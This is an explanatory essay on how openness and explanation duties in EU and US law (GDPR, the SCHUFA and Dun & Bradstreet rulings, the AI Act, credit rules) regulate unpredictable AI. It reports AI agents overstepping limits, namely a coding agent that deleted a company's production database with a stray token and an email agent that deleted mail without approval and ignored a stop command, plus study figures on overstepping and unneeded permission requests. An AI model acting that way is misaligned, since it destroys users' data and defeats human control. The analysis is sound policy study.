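# Openness and explainability as tools for regulating unpredictable AI systems

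## Why regulators ask for openness and explanation

Lawmakers who worry that an AI system will behave unpredictably tend to ask for openness, explanation, or both. Openness means giving outsiders access to a system's code, learned parameters, data, documentation or test results. An explanation is an account, for a particular audience, of why the system produced an output or how it behaves in general. Both demands have been common for years. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. Buiten (2019), in *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, traces such calls to a fear of unpredictable and uncontrollable machines. One of her examples is a House of Lords committee that would accept systems that substantially affect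 someone's life only if those systems could fully explain their decisions.

The information a regulator needs varies a good deal from case to case. In July 2025 the Attorney General of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. Earnest sent rejected applicants notices with reasons, but some of these were inaccurate, according to the Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office also alleged that one model used the average default rate at an applicant's school, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It further alleged that a "knockout rule" automatically rejected people because of their immigration status, and that nobody had tested the models for unequal effects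 on different groups. Because the company settled, these remain allegations. To investigate a case like this, a regulator needs the true reasons for an individual refusal, the list of variables the models used, and the pattern of decisions across all applicants.

In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks in several steps by using software tools, was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. It ran into a problem with its login credentials, found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, also destroyed the backups, and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production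 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A regulator would ask what instructions the agent had, why a stray token could be used to delete everything, whether any step required a person's approval, and whether the producer had seen such behaviour in testing. Most of the answers are in logs and permission settings, and very little of the inquiry requires examining the model's internals.

### Four sources of unpredictability

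A system is unpredictable when its producer (whoever builds it or puts it on the market) or its users cannot say in advance what it will do in an untested situation. One reason is that most current systems run on rules no programmer wrote. In supervised learning, Buiten's standard case, developers supply many examples with answers attached, and the program derives rules for matching examples to answers. It may derive rules that the developers would have rejected. If few women appear among past hires, a hiring model can learn to prefer men. Removing the sensitive variable does not reliably help, because a model can infer ethnicity, for example, from a home address. General-purpose models, which handle a wide variety of tasks, are even harder to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, states that their behaviour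 is often difficult to predict, "even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly).

AI systems can also behave unexpectedly when inputs differ from their training data. Buiten describes a program that outperformed dermatologists at spotting skin cancer in photographs. Its training pictures showed mostly white skin, so it might do worse on patients with darker skin. A high test score would not reveal this if the test pictures also showed mostly white skin. More testing reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The international report found that evaluations before release do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

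AI systems can also change after approval, so the public may use a different version from the one an inspector examined. Microsoft's chatbot Tay adapted its language to the people who wrote to it, and within hours Twitter users had it producing racist messages. Producers also change systems, sometimes automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a product whose safety mechanism switched the work to a different model before a destructive error. The switch may have contributed to the error. Documentation of the original model, however accurate, would not have covered the model in use when the error occurred.

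Agents are also hard to predict because they work in open surroundings. A credit model receives a form with fixed fields, whereas an agent encounters whatever is in the inbox or file system. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents in such settings exceed what a user has allowed. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping. Each task had an instruction, criteria for finishing the job, and a list of actions that went beyond the instruction. The simulated environment left those actions possible but always provided a way to finish without them. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, the software around it and its settings. Extra reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents overstepped more often under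 the ordinary pressures of the job (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

The 19.2% figure means that reading the instruction is a poor way to predict what an agent will do, but it is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in daily use, because the tasks are based on known failures. Agents can also be too cautious. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, counts 81 cases in which the agent asked for permission it did not need, alongside 498 of work beyond the task's scope and 276 of consequential steps taken without asking.

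### Surprise, opacity and control

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out or understanding how a system produces its outputs. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) attributes it to two causes. Some systems involve statistics over so many variables that laypeople, and often experts, cannot follow them. In other cases, a company withholds the model's internals, data and prompts as trade secrets. A disclosure order can end the secrecy, but the system will still be too complex for many people to understand.

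A system can surprise people even when its code is public. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent started deleting emails, apparently because her instruction was lost when the software condensed all the mail to fit the model's working memory. A system can also be predictable without being understandable to the people it affects. Earnest's alleged knockout rule was highly predictable, but an applicant who did not know about it would have had no idea why they were refused.

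Control is people's ability to prevent, stop or correct what a system does. When Yue told the agent to stop, it kept going, and she had to run to her computer to halt it. Tay also surprised its makers, but Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Predictability does not guarantee control. A deletion script that does exactly what its author wrote is predictable, but if it finishes in nine seconds, it is too fast for anyone to interrupt.

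The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI named opaqueness, complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour as separate reasons why existing law might be hard to enforce, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper What Are The Practical Implications*. Others in the debate distinguish these problems less clearly. Buiten writes that part of the problem is that "we cannot control what we do not understand", although her own example of Tay suggests that people can switch off a system without understanding it well. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the more careful point that opacity can make a system unpredictable for its users and may weaken their control over it. Whether reducing opacity restores some of that control is an empirical question.

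### What producers can open and what they can explain

Openness comes in degrees. Source code shows how developers set up the learning and how the system handles its inputs, but in a machine-learning system the learned rules are in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone who has the parameters can run the model privately on as many test cases as they like, though they would learn almost nothing from reading the numbers. Someone with access to the training data can search it for skewed samples and inherited prejudice. Documentation records what the producer intended and assumed, and test results show how the system performed on the cases the testers chose. Buiten considers openness about data and outcomes more feasible than openness about the decision process in between. She adds that even published source code is only a snapshot, particularly if the system keeps learning.

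Access of this kind is not yet an explanation. The most direct way to get one is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. The usual example is a decision tree, where every output comes from a single path through a series of branching questions. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) allows that one could call this path the system's reasoning. Neural networks, which underlie most of today's prominent systems, have no such path.

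Engineers often explain complicated models post hoc, using a separate method that analyses the finished model without simplifying it. Feature attribution, of which SHAP is the best-known method, assigns each input a share of the output. A lender might learn, for example, that an applicant's debts counted most heavily against her. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the result, such as that she would have got the loan if she had asked for a smaller amount.

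Language models can also supply stated reasoning, meaning written reasons for their own answers or actions. After the deletion at PocketOS, the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain its action. Its reply included the words "I guessed instead of verifying", according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*. The law firm Debevoise warns in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that a model's answer to such a question is almost certainly inaccurate, because the model lacks information about how it produces its outputs. Experiments can test this claim by measuring faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Fluent prose is not evidence of faithfulness, and explanations from post-hoc methods may also be unfaithful. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to identify the computations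 inside a neural network.

Not every decision calls for that much depth. Debevoise gives the example of a lender that refuses a mortgage and cites a low credit score, high debt relative to income and insufficient collateral. The firm calls this "rationale explainability" and notes that US credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons, but not to explain how every factor combined. It argues that a human loan officer could not explain that fully either. That seems right for a single refusal, but it is less reassuring about the system as a whole, because a model's blind spot affects every applicant rather than only those who see a particular officer.

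### Who receives the information, and what for

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) dates the term "explainability" to the 1980s and 1990s, when developers wanted to understand their systems well enough to control quality and fix bugs. Regulators adopted the idea later for other purposes, which vary with who is asking for the explanation.

When an organisation makes a decision about someone with an AI system's help, the affected person could use an explanation to contest the decision or to find a wrong figure in her file. If she has to sue, she may need to prove that the system caused her loss, and *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) treats opacity as likely to remain one of the most serious obstacles to proving this. The operator, the organisation that uses the system, needs an explanation to know when to override an output. The producer needs one to repair the system. A public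 authority needs one to justify sanctioning a company or taking no action.

A duty to explain may influence decisions before anyone reads an explanation. O'Shaughnessy quotes the US Senate's view in 1976 that creditors who know they must give reasons will be discouraged from discriminating. One lending officer described having to ask whether the company would be comfortable telling the world that it relied on each variable. Other analysts doubt that the notices giving these reasons help applicants much in practice.

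An explanation that suits one audience can be useless to another. *Non-Asimov Explanations* points out that a technically correct description of a model may be as opaque to a court as the model itself, and Buiten adds that most people gain little from access to code. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) proposes that designers start with the people who will receive the explanation. It also matters who can act on the explanation. O'Shaughnessy, drawing on work by Metcalf and colleagues, warns against leaving explanations to developers alone, because the same company then produces the information, judges it and decides what to do about it.

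Abiri would object to judging explanations only by their practical use. He argues that opacity undermines the legitimacy of a system that governs people, however accurate the system is, because the public cannot recognise an authority as rightful when its logic is hidden. His argument concerns what those in power owe the people under them, and it could succeed even if explanations never prevented an error. It does not help a regulator judge whether an explanation will make an unpredictable system easier to manage.

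The test for information about an AI system is whether it lets its recipient predict, correct or challenge the system better than they could without it. It should also be compared with real alternatives. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) treated explanation as one of many means of accountability, and sometimes a test result or a working off switch will do more. If the Attorney General was right about Earnest's notices, they failed this test and also did some harm, since an applicant who believed a wrong reason would have tried to fix the wrong thing. The PocketOS agent's confession was little better, because Crane could not tell from it whether the next agent would behave the same way. Learning that a token in an unrelated file could delete the company's database was far more useful, because he could revoke the token.

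## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

Most legal duties to explain an AI system's output are owed to the affected person after a decision. For example, someone whose loan or job application is rejected may ask why. Operators and public authorities mostly receive instructions, documentation, logs and test results instead, much of which concerns how the system can be expected to behave in future cases. The European Union spreads these duties over several laws with different starting dates. The best-known American duty dates from the 1970s and covers only credit.

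### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

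Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The phrase "meaningful information" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which govern what a company must tell people in advance. Some lawyers therefore concluded that an abstract description of the mechanism would satisfy Article 15 too. Radtke rejects this reading in *Right to explanation*, arguing that an access request would add nothing if it produced the same general text, and that a company can say more about a specific decision once it has made it.

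The word "solely" caused another difficulty when a credit agency calculated a score and a lender made the decision. The agency could say that it had not made a decision, and the lender could say that it did not know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The person could then demand the explanation from the agency, which knew the method. The ruling probably does not cover cases where a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence,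 though the Court left the boundary vague.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The next case concerned what such a company must disclose. An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

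In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The agency had given her a score and stated that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The court found that she could not tell from this how the agency had forecast her behaviour. The ruling became final, but the agency supplied nothing further. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough.

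CK sued again, and a Vienna administrative court had to decide what information the agency had to give her. It appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency should also supply the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information given to CK showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

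The Vienna court referred the matter to the CJEU, which waited for the *SCHUFA* ruling and answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had first won. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (C-203/22), the CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h). A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, however complex the calculation, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Because it must cover what was "actually applied", a general account of how scoring usually works is not enough. If the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, the agency would have to explain how the real profiling had produced a result so different from the one it had shown CK.

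The Court derived all this from the right to contest an automated decision, which is hard to use without knowing the reasons for the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough to make that right usable, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible. Much of the expert's list would therefore fail as an explanation to CK. Companies that want to keep their formulas secret will welcome this, but they also cannot meet the duty by sending an applicant several pages of mathematics.

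The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The suggestion takes up a single paragraph and concerns one kind of profiling. Radtke notes its unusual context, a possibly incorrect high score followed by a refusal, but expects counterfactuals to suit companies in other cases too. Counterfactuals are appealing because they are short and keep the formula secret. But a counterfactual for CK would not show how the model treats everyone else, and nothing in the judgment requires the agency to use the same model when she applies again.

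As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. A company that invokes trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see.

The expert's formula and comparison scores could therefore still serve as evidence for a judge. CK would receive an explanation that she can understand but may be unable to verify, and the judge could use the formula and scores to check it. This arrangement is sensible if somebody asks for the check. But few people will spend years in court over a phone contract, so most explanations under Article 15 will probably go unchecked.

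### What the data omnibus would change

Articles 15 and 22 are under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that is separate from the one on AI discussed below. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may take fully automated decisions. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This second change would settle an important dispute in companies' favour, although the law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, describes the proposal as refining aspects of the article.

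The proposal affects Article 15 less directly, through the general rules on access requests. According to Mondaq, a company could charge for or refuse a request from someone who abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would still have to show that the request was manifestly unfounded or excessive, but under a new recital, only to a "reasonable level". Someone in CK's position should be fairly safe, because the CJEU named contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right. A company could more easily charge or refuse a borrower who wanted the information mainly as evidence for a different lawsuit.

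Member states have resisted parts of the plan. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the first draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from its presidency, lists more than a dozen simplifications of data protection law, none of them to Article 22. The list includes new criteria for judging when a request is excessive. Some governments wanted to let companies refuse a request on "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was abusive, but the presidency objected that this would affect people's exercise of their rights.

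The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has agreed on its own position. Meanwhile, the existing articles remain in force as the CJEU has interpreted them.

### Newer rights in consumer credit and the AI Act

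The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, avoids the argument about "solely". Its Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can obtain from the lender a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision, which ties the explanation closely to a remedy. The directive would probably not have helped CK, however, because its definition of credit excludes continuing services that a customer pays for in instalments.

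Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a broader right. It covers the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. When an operator bases a decision on such a system's output, the affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

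Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Radtke therefore thinks that it adds little after *Dun & Bradstreet*. In his view, it mainly adds information about the system's role, such as how several AI systems interacted, which could help someone bring a product liability claim. He seems right about fully automated decisions, but underrates what Article 86 adds when people are involved. A recruiter who reads an AI ranking and then makes up her own mind may owe no explanation under the GDPR, but she could still owe one under Article 86 because she used the system's output.

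It is hard to say whether anyone can rely on Article 86 today. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the act's main rules on high-risk systems. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The rules for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems, set requirements for them and impose duties on producers and operators.

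The omnibus neither amends nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the act's general starting date is still August 2026. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

The practical effect of the Article 86 right to an explanation is much less certain. Article 86 concerns "high-risk" systems, but the provision that gives Annex III systems this status is among those postponed. An operator could argue that the right covers no systems before December 2027. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists the systems.

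Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. Under the text as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the act covers companies responsible for older high-risk systems only if the design of those systems changes significantly after the Chapter III rules start. Read literally, this means a bank doesn't have to explain decisions under Article 86 if they rely on a scoring model put into service before December 2027, including the one it uses now, unless the model is substantially redesigned after that date. Producers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Courts may read the provision more narrowly, but for now a rejected applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR or, for a loan, the Consumer Credit Directive.

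### The American duty to give principal reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

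The duty is limited in other respects. The official commentary to Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also allows a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, so a notice may state "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A counterfactual of the kind the CJEU suggested would be more useful to someone planning another application. But an American lender must send a notice to every rejected applicant, whereas someone in Europe has to know about Article 15 and invoke it.

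The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer regulator, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and cannot excuse themselves by saying that their technology is too opaque to understand. In a circular the following year, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it did not reflect the real one.

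The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau did not question the circulars' content in its notice and gave its general policy against issuing guidance as the reason. The withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

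Withdrawing guidance does not change the statute or Regulation B, so a lender with an opaque model must still give applicants the real principal reasons. Some lenders may become bolder now that there is no current federal statement that opacity is no defence. State enforcement continued after the withdrawal. Two months later, Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest, which included the allegation of inaccurate notices.

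### What operators must be able to understand

The AI Act's duties towards operators concern how they will use a system. Under Article 13, a producer must design a high-risk system so that the operator can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and the kind of input data it needs. A hospital could learn from the instructions that a skin cancer program had been tested mostly on white skin, which would help it more than an explanation of how the program classified one photograph.

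Article 13 also requires producers to provide information about the system's technical ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". They must help operators interpret outputs, but the article does not clearly require them to build a tool that explains each decision.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Finally, they must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

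Some of these abilities depend on explanation, but the ability to stop the system barely does. By requiring that ability, Article 14 regulates controllability directly, which makes it better suited to unpredictable systems than a right to be given reasons after the event. But it applies only to high-risk systems, which would not ordinarily include a general email assistant like the one Summer Yue had to stop.

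Both articles fall within the postponed part of the act. The European Parliament and Council also weakened a duty that already applied to all operators and producers. Operators and producers previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff, and now have to take measures to support its development. The preamble cites the burden on smaller companies. Once the postponed rules begin, operators of high-risk systems will still have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

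### What producers must know and show to authorities

Producers must give much more detail to authorities than to the public. Before selling a high-risk system, a producer will have to document its general logic, main design choices, training data, test results and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The system must also log events automatically, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Authorities can ask for the documentation and the training data, and for the source code if testing and other checks have proved insufficient. The producer must keep monitoring the system after sale and report serious incidents. These duties assume that the producer has tested the system and knows where it tends to fail, but not that it can follow every computation in the model.

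Under the AI omnibus, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights now request this material from the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. That body must obtain it from the producer or operator where necessary. The European Parliament and Council also gave the Commission's AI Office power to inspect companies under its direct supervision. It can impose daily penalties to make them provide "correct or complete answers or explanations". The AI Act and a growing body of other law place separate disclosure duties on developers of the most capable models.

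One new prohibition addresses dangerous outputs without requiring an explanation of why the model produced them. Since 2 December 2026, producers may not market AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Producers therefore have good reason to find out what their systems will generate under likely misuse, and they can do so through repeated testing even when nobody can explain an individual image.

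Product safety law creates a similar incentive for consumer goods. Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required manufacturers to analyse their products' risks and document the analysis. Where relevant, the safety assessment must take account of a product's ability to learn and change, so describing the product as it was on the day of sale is not enough.

The new Product Liability Directive makes producers that cannot account for a defect more likely to be held liable. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people do not have to prove negligence, but they must prove a defect and its causal link to the damage. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence and present it understandably. If the producer fails to comply, the court must presume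 that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if it appears likely but technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove.

These presumptions shift part of the risk of opacity from the injured person to the producer. A producer can still often avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The producer's own ignorance is not a defence, because the test concerns the general state of knowledge. Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, property damage or the loss of private data, so it would not help a rejected borrower or a company like PocketOS that lost a business database.

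### When the operator owes the explanation and the producer holds the evidence

Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a software company and runs it on its own computers. The Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 and the American credit rules all require the bank to give the explanation. But the software company chose the training data, ran the tests and may keep the model's design secret from the bank. The bank can see the applicant's data and the resulting score. Unless its contract gives it more information, it may have to guess how the data led to the score or use a post-hoc explanation method whose answer it cannot verify.

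*SCHUFA* narrows this gap for credit agencies, because an agency that scores applicants handles their personal data and counts as the decision-maker when lenders rely heavily on its scores. The ruling does not obviously apply to a software company that never receives applicants' data. Article 13 of the AI Act will require that company to give the bank instructions, which may help the bank understand the model in general but need not explain a particular refusal. The product liability directive can force the company to disclose evidence, but not in a case about a refused loan.

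The postponement temporarily makes matters worse. If a court decided that Article 86 already binds operators, a bank would owe explanations more than a year before the producer had to supply the instructions that Article 13 requires. The obvious remedy is for the bank to refuse to buy a model unless the contract requires the seller to provide faithful reasons for individual outputs, access for testing and notice of changes. Large banks can probably obtain such terms. A small employer buying a standard recruitment tool has much less bargaining power, and the applicants it rejects have none.

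In the table, "past" marks duties that concern a decision or harm that has already occurred, and "future" marks duties that concern how the system may behave in later cases. A counterfactual about a past refusal may help someone prepare a new application, but it does not guarantee the next decision.

| Recipient | Source of the duty and starting date | Content owed | Purpose | Past or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
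| Affected person | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h); 2018 | Procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Contest an automated decision | Past |
| Credit applicant in the EU | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8); 20 November 2026 | Explanation of the assessment, its logic, risks and effect on the decision | Give her view and obtain a review | Past |
| Affected person | AI Act, Article 86; formally 2 August 2026, practical effect uncertain | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | Understand and challenge the decision | Past |
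| Credit applicant in the US | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B; 1970s | Specific principal reasons for refusal | Discover errors and discourage discrimination | Past |
| Operator | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14; 2 December 2027 for listed systems | Instructions, known limits, and means to interpret, override and stop the system | Use and oversee the system properly | Future |
| Public authority | AI Act rules on documentation and logs; 2 December 2027 for listed systems | Design, data, test results and records of events | Check compliance and investigate incidents | Both: documentation mainly future, logs past |
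| Product safety authority | General Product Safety Regulation; December 2024 | Risk analysis and technical documentation | Keep dangerous consumer products off the market | Future |
| Injured person and court | Product Liability Directive; products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Relevant evidence in understandable form | Prove a defect and obtain compensation | Past |

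## Legal and philosophical arguments about explanation as regulation

Judges and officials had to give reasons for their decisions long before anyone used computers to make them. Lawmakers have now extended this requirement to AI systems. Defenders say that people need reasons to plan and to object to decisions. Most critics agree, but doubt that an explanation of a model can meet this need. Other writers ask what the law should do if nobody can foresee how a system will behave.

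### The case for a right to explanation

In *Binary Governance*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski distinguishes three concerns behind calls to regulate algorithmic decisions. Some people want to protect human dignity and autonomy, some doubt that an algorithm's reasoning is a legitimate basis for a decision, and some want to prevent consequences such as error and bias. She thinks no single approach can address all three, so she would combine individual rights with oversight of whole systems. An explanation can address one concern without addressing another. For example, a rejected loan applicant may feel respected because the lender explained its decision, even if its model keeps making the same mistakes.

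Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, based their argument on the text of the GDPR. The regulation lets people contest certain automated decisions, and nobody can contest a decision properly without knowing how the company reached it. They concluded that the "meaningful information" a company owes must be enough for a person to use her rights. The CJEU adopted much the same reasoning in 2025, but its ruling did not settle whether lawmakers were wise to create the right.

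Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends it on moral grounds. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot avoid certain institutions, such as the criminal justice system, that have great power over their lives.
2. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can make their interests heard, adjust their conduct to the rules and get mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh calls this "informed self-advocacy".
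3. People cannot do this without an explanation of the rules.
4. Decision-makers can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to them.

For the third premise, Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants with so little evidence would have done nothing, because they would not have known why the employer thought the test was relevant or whether the employer was right to think so.

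Her proposal is fairly modest. Decision-makers would describe their rules in general terms, say why the rules are appropriate, and tell people what generally helps someone satisfy them. Experts would help people understand this information for free. Nobody would have to reconstruct each calculation. One of her examples is an Australian welfare system that sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. It assumed claimants earned their yearly income evenly across the year, and anyone who knew that rule could see the fault.

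Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, accept that self-advocacy matters but deny that it supports a general right to explanation. To serve self-advocacy, an explanation must be true and the recipient must be able to check it. But some decision-makers have to discover the relevant criteria as they decide. Someone hiring a researcher, for instance, may recognise a promising idea without having listed its qualities in advance. If she could rely only on reasons that others can verify, she would choose worse. They see the same conflict between verifiable reasons and good decisions in AI systems. They would still require full explanations where these are needed for legality, fairness or trust.

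Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain or a poor way to get what people want from it. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a right to explanation.

These objections do little to weaken the Australian example, because somebody wrote the income rule and could have published it. They are a bigger problem for a neural network that scores loan applicants, because nobody wrote its rule and any general description of it has to come from a post-hoc method. Such methods are available and easy to use, as Vredenburgh's fourth premise requires, but the explanations they produce don't help the applicant if they are false.

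### What reasons are for

In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2024) ask why lawyers want reasons and whether explanations of AI outputs serve the same purposes. An earlier version of their argument, *The Case Against Explainability*, identifies four such purposes.

One purpose of requiring an explanation is to improve the decision itself. A judge who must write down her reasons takes more time, and she may worry about what colleagues or an appeal court will think. Such concerns don't influence a prediction algorithm, and an explanation computed afterwards has no effect on the prediction.

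Reasons also support due process by giving people something to challenge. But the outputs of explanation methods such as SHAP are better understood as clues than as reasons, and an expert can follow them up to find the real cause of a decision. Many laypeople would struggle to read the charts. A company also has little incentive to help, since an applicant usually wants the explanation to overturn the company's decision.

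A third purpose is to respect people as agents who can judge and argue for themselves. The three scholars doubt that a machine can show this respect, though they leave the question to philosophers.

Finally, reasons give decision-makers authority because people more readily accept decisions that come with reasons. AI explanations serve this purpose very well, which worries the three scholars. They cite research in which GPT-4 wrote coherent explanations for wrong answers, and another study in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. If explanations persuade people but serve none of the other purposes of giving reasons, they mainly help the company.

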